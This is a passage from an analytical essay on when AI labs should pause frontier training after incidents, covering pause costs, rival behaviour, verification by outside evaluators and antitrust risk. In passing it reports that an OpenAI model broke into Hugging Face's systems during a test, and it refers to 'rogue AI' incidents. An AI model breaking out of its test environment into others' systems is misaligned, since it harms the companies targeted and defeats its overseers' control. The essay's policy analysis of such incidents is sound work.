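where *p* is how much the pause reduces the lab's chance of an accident, *H* is what an accident would cost it, *k* is the cost of the delay and *T* is the business it would lose to rivals. Harm to competitors and to the public appears nowhere in the formula, so a pause can be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the lab.

The cases in other industries are mainly evidence about *T*, which is probably small for a short pause in training. They provide much less evidence about *p*. OpenAI had another incident within weeks of tightening its safeguards, so a pause may reduce the risk by less than a lab hopes.

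### How long to pause, and what to stop

The cost of a pause can grow much faster than its length, because customers who always want the newest model leave first and others follow as the lab falls further behind. Suppose a lab sells $1 billion a week and loses 1% of its sales in the first week that its next model is late, 2% in the second, and so on. A two-week delay costs $30 million, while a 26-week delay costs about $3.5 billion, or 117 times as much for a delay 13 times as long.

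Also, nobody can plan around an open-ended pause. Customers may sign long contracts elsewhere, and researchers may leave, as Cruise's staff did. But if a lab sets a date for resuming, its safeguards may not be ready by then.

Anthropic tried to combine the two approaches in November 2026, when it delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks and said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

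How much a lab loses by pausing also depends on what it stops. A lab that withdraws a product immediately loses that product's sales, while one that only stops training keeps selling what it has. Anthropic's delay falls between the two, since customers kept the older models but had to wait for the new one. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the new model, which could slow its research, because labs use their models to help build the next ones.

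But the pause that disrupts a lab least may not address the danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so it made sense to stop work and strengthen the test environment. If customers were using a released model to break into computers, pausing the training of its successor would not stop them.

A lab short of computing power gives up less by pausing, because it can use the chips this frees to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI froze new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. The shortage makes it harder for competitors to judge how much OpenAI was willing to sacrifice by pausing, though it doesn't show that the company's pauses were insincere.

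### Whether rivals follow

Amodei believes that a lab can draw others towards safer behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new employees who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for a leading lab but still works to some extent for one that is behind.

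There is some evidence that rivals follow when one lab acts first on safety. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But adopting these policies was much less of a sacrifice than pausing would be, and clauses about competitors later spread among the labs too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab that leads in order to set a good example also pushes others to race faster. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

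The evidence on whether rivals also pause is mixed. After Uber's fatal crash, Toyota and Nvidia suspended their self-driving tests, but Waymo, the leader, kept driving. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses seem to have overlapped in August 2026, but each lab had its own incidents, so neither was necessarily following the other.

Drug development offers a larger sample. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examined what companies do with their own projects when a competitor's drug fails. The failure leaves them more of the market, which is a reason to continue, but it may also show that a scientific approach they share doesn't work, which is a reason to stop. Krieger used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in how often companies ended projects after such news with the change for projects without it.

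The effect of learning from a competitor's failed drug outweighed the effect of reduced competition. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects when the failed drug was for the same disease and used the same technology, and they responded less when it had less in common with theirs.

A doubled rate can still be low. If 3% of projects would normally end in a given quarter, doubling that to 6% still leaves 94% continuing. Drug companies also stop projects when those projects become less likely to make money, whereas an AI lab may draw the opposite lesson from a competitor's accident. A model that breaks into another company's computers is dangerous, but it is also evidence that the methods used to train it produce very capable models. I therefore expect a competitor to check its own safeguards after such an incident, but not necessarily to stop training.

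### Pauses that depend on others

In the first payoff table, lab A could promise to pause if and only if B does. B would then have to choose between both labs continuing, where it loses 2, and both pausing, where it loses 1, so it should pause. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed something like this with OpenAI's staff in September, suggesting a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

Such a promise works only if A can check that B has stopped. A training run inside a data centre is harder to see than a grounded aircraft. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has let outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. If every lab did the same, evaluators could confirm a pause without passing one lab's secrets to another. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and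 rules for reporting incidents, which would make it easier to compare labs.

The racing model is a reason for some caution about which information labs share. Evidence that a competitor has paused can help everyone slow down, but a leader who learns that a rival is close behind can take more risks. OpenAI has started publishing results over time for how well its models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress. Labs would need a measure like this to agree on thresholds, but it would also let each of them see how close the race is.

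A government order that covers every lab would remove the fear of losing business to a competitor, at least a domestic one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action by the labs with government measures that change their incentives. Amodei suggests that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is necessary. He prefers this to a limit on computing power for AI research, because a lab that builds better safeguards could resume sooner.

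An order covering only American labs could help Chinese ones, so Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A general stop would also delay careful labs, not just careless ones, and it could last longer than planned, as deepwater drillers found after the BP spill.

### Antitrust law

The labs could also agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

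A company may normally slow down on its own, and several may do so at the same time if each decides independently. They run a legal risk if they agree with each other to slow down. Courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. A public call for regulation is therefore much safer than a private deal about when to restart training.

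A safety motive may not protect the labs under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that stopped its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

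One reason for this suspicion is that companies can also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled the case.

Before the subscribers sued, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would help labs in the situation shown in the first payoff table, where both would gain from a joint pause but neither will pause alone. But labs could also use the talks to delay products or keep prices high. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which subjects labs may discuss, such as incidents and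 test methods, without allowing them to agree on release dates.

### Why a rival's gain doesn't mean less safety

Share prices reflect expected profit, not safety, so a rise in a competitor's shares when a lab pauses doesn't prove that the pause helped a less careful company, though opponents of pausing alone might read it that way. The competitor's safeguards may be just as good or better, and if they are better, customers who switch to it could make the world safer.

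Even a pause that makes a competitor more reckless can reduce the overall risk of a serious accident. Suppose lab A has a 4% chance of causing one this year, and a pause would cut that to 1%. Lab B has a 2% chance, which rises to 2.5% because it hurries to exploit the pause, and its share price goes up. The combined risk still falls from about 6% to about 3.5%. The pause would make accidents more likely overall only if it raised B's risk by more than about three percentage points.

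To estimate that increase, researchers would need to know whether B shortened its safety tests, weakened its safeguards or had more incidents while A was paused. Outside evaluators working at both labs could collect that information.
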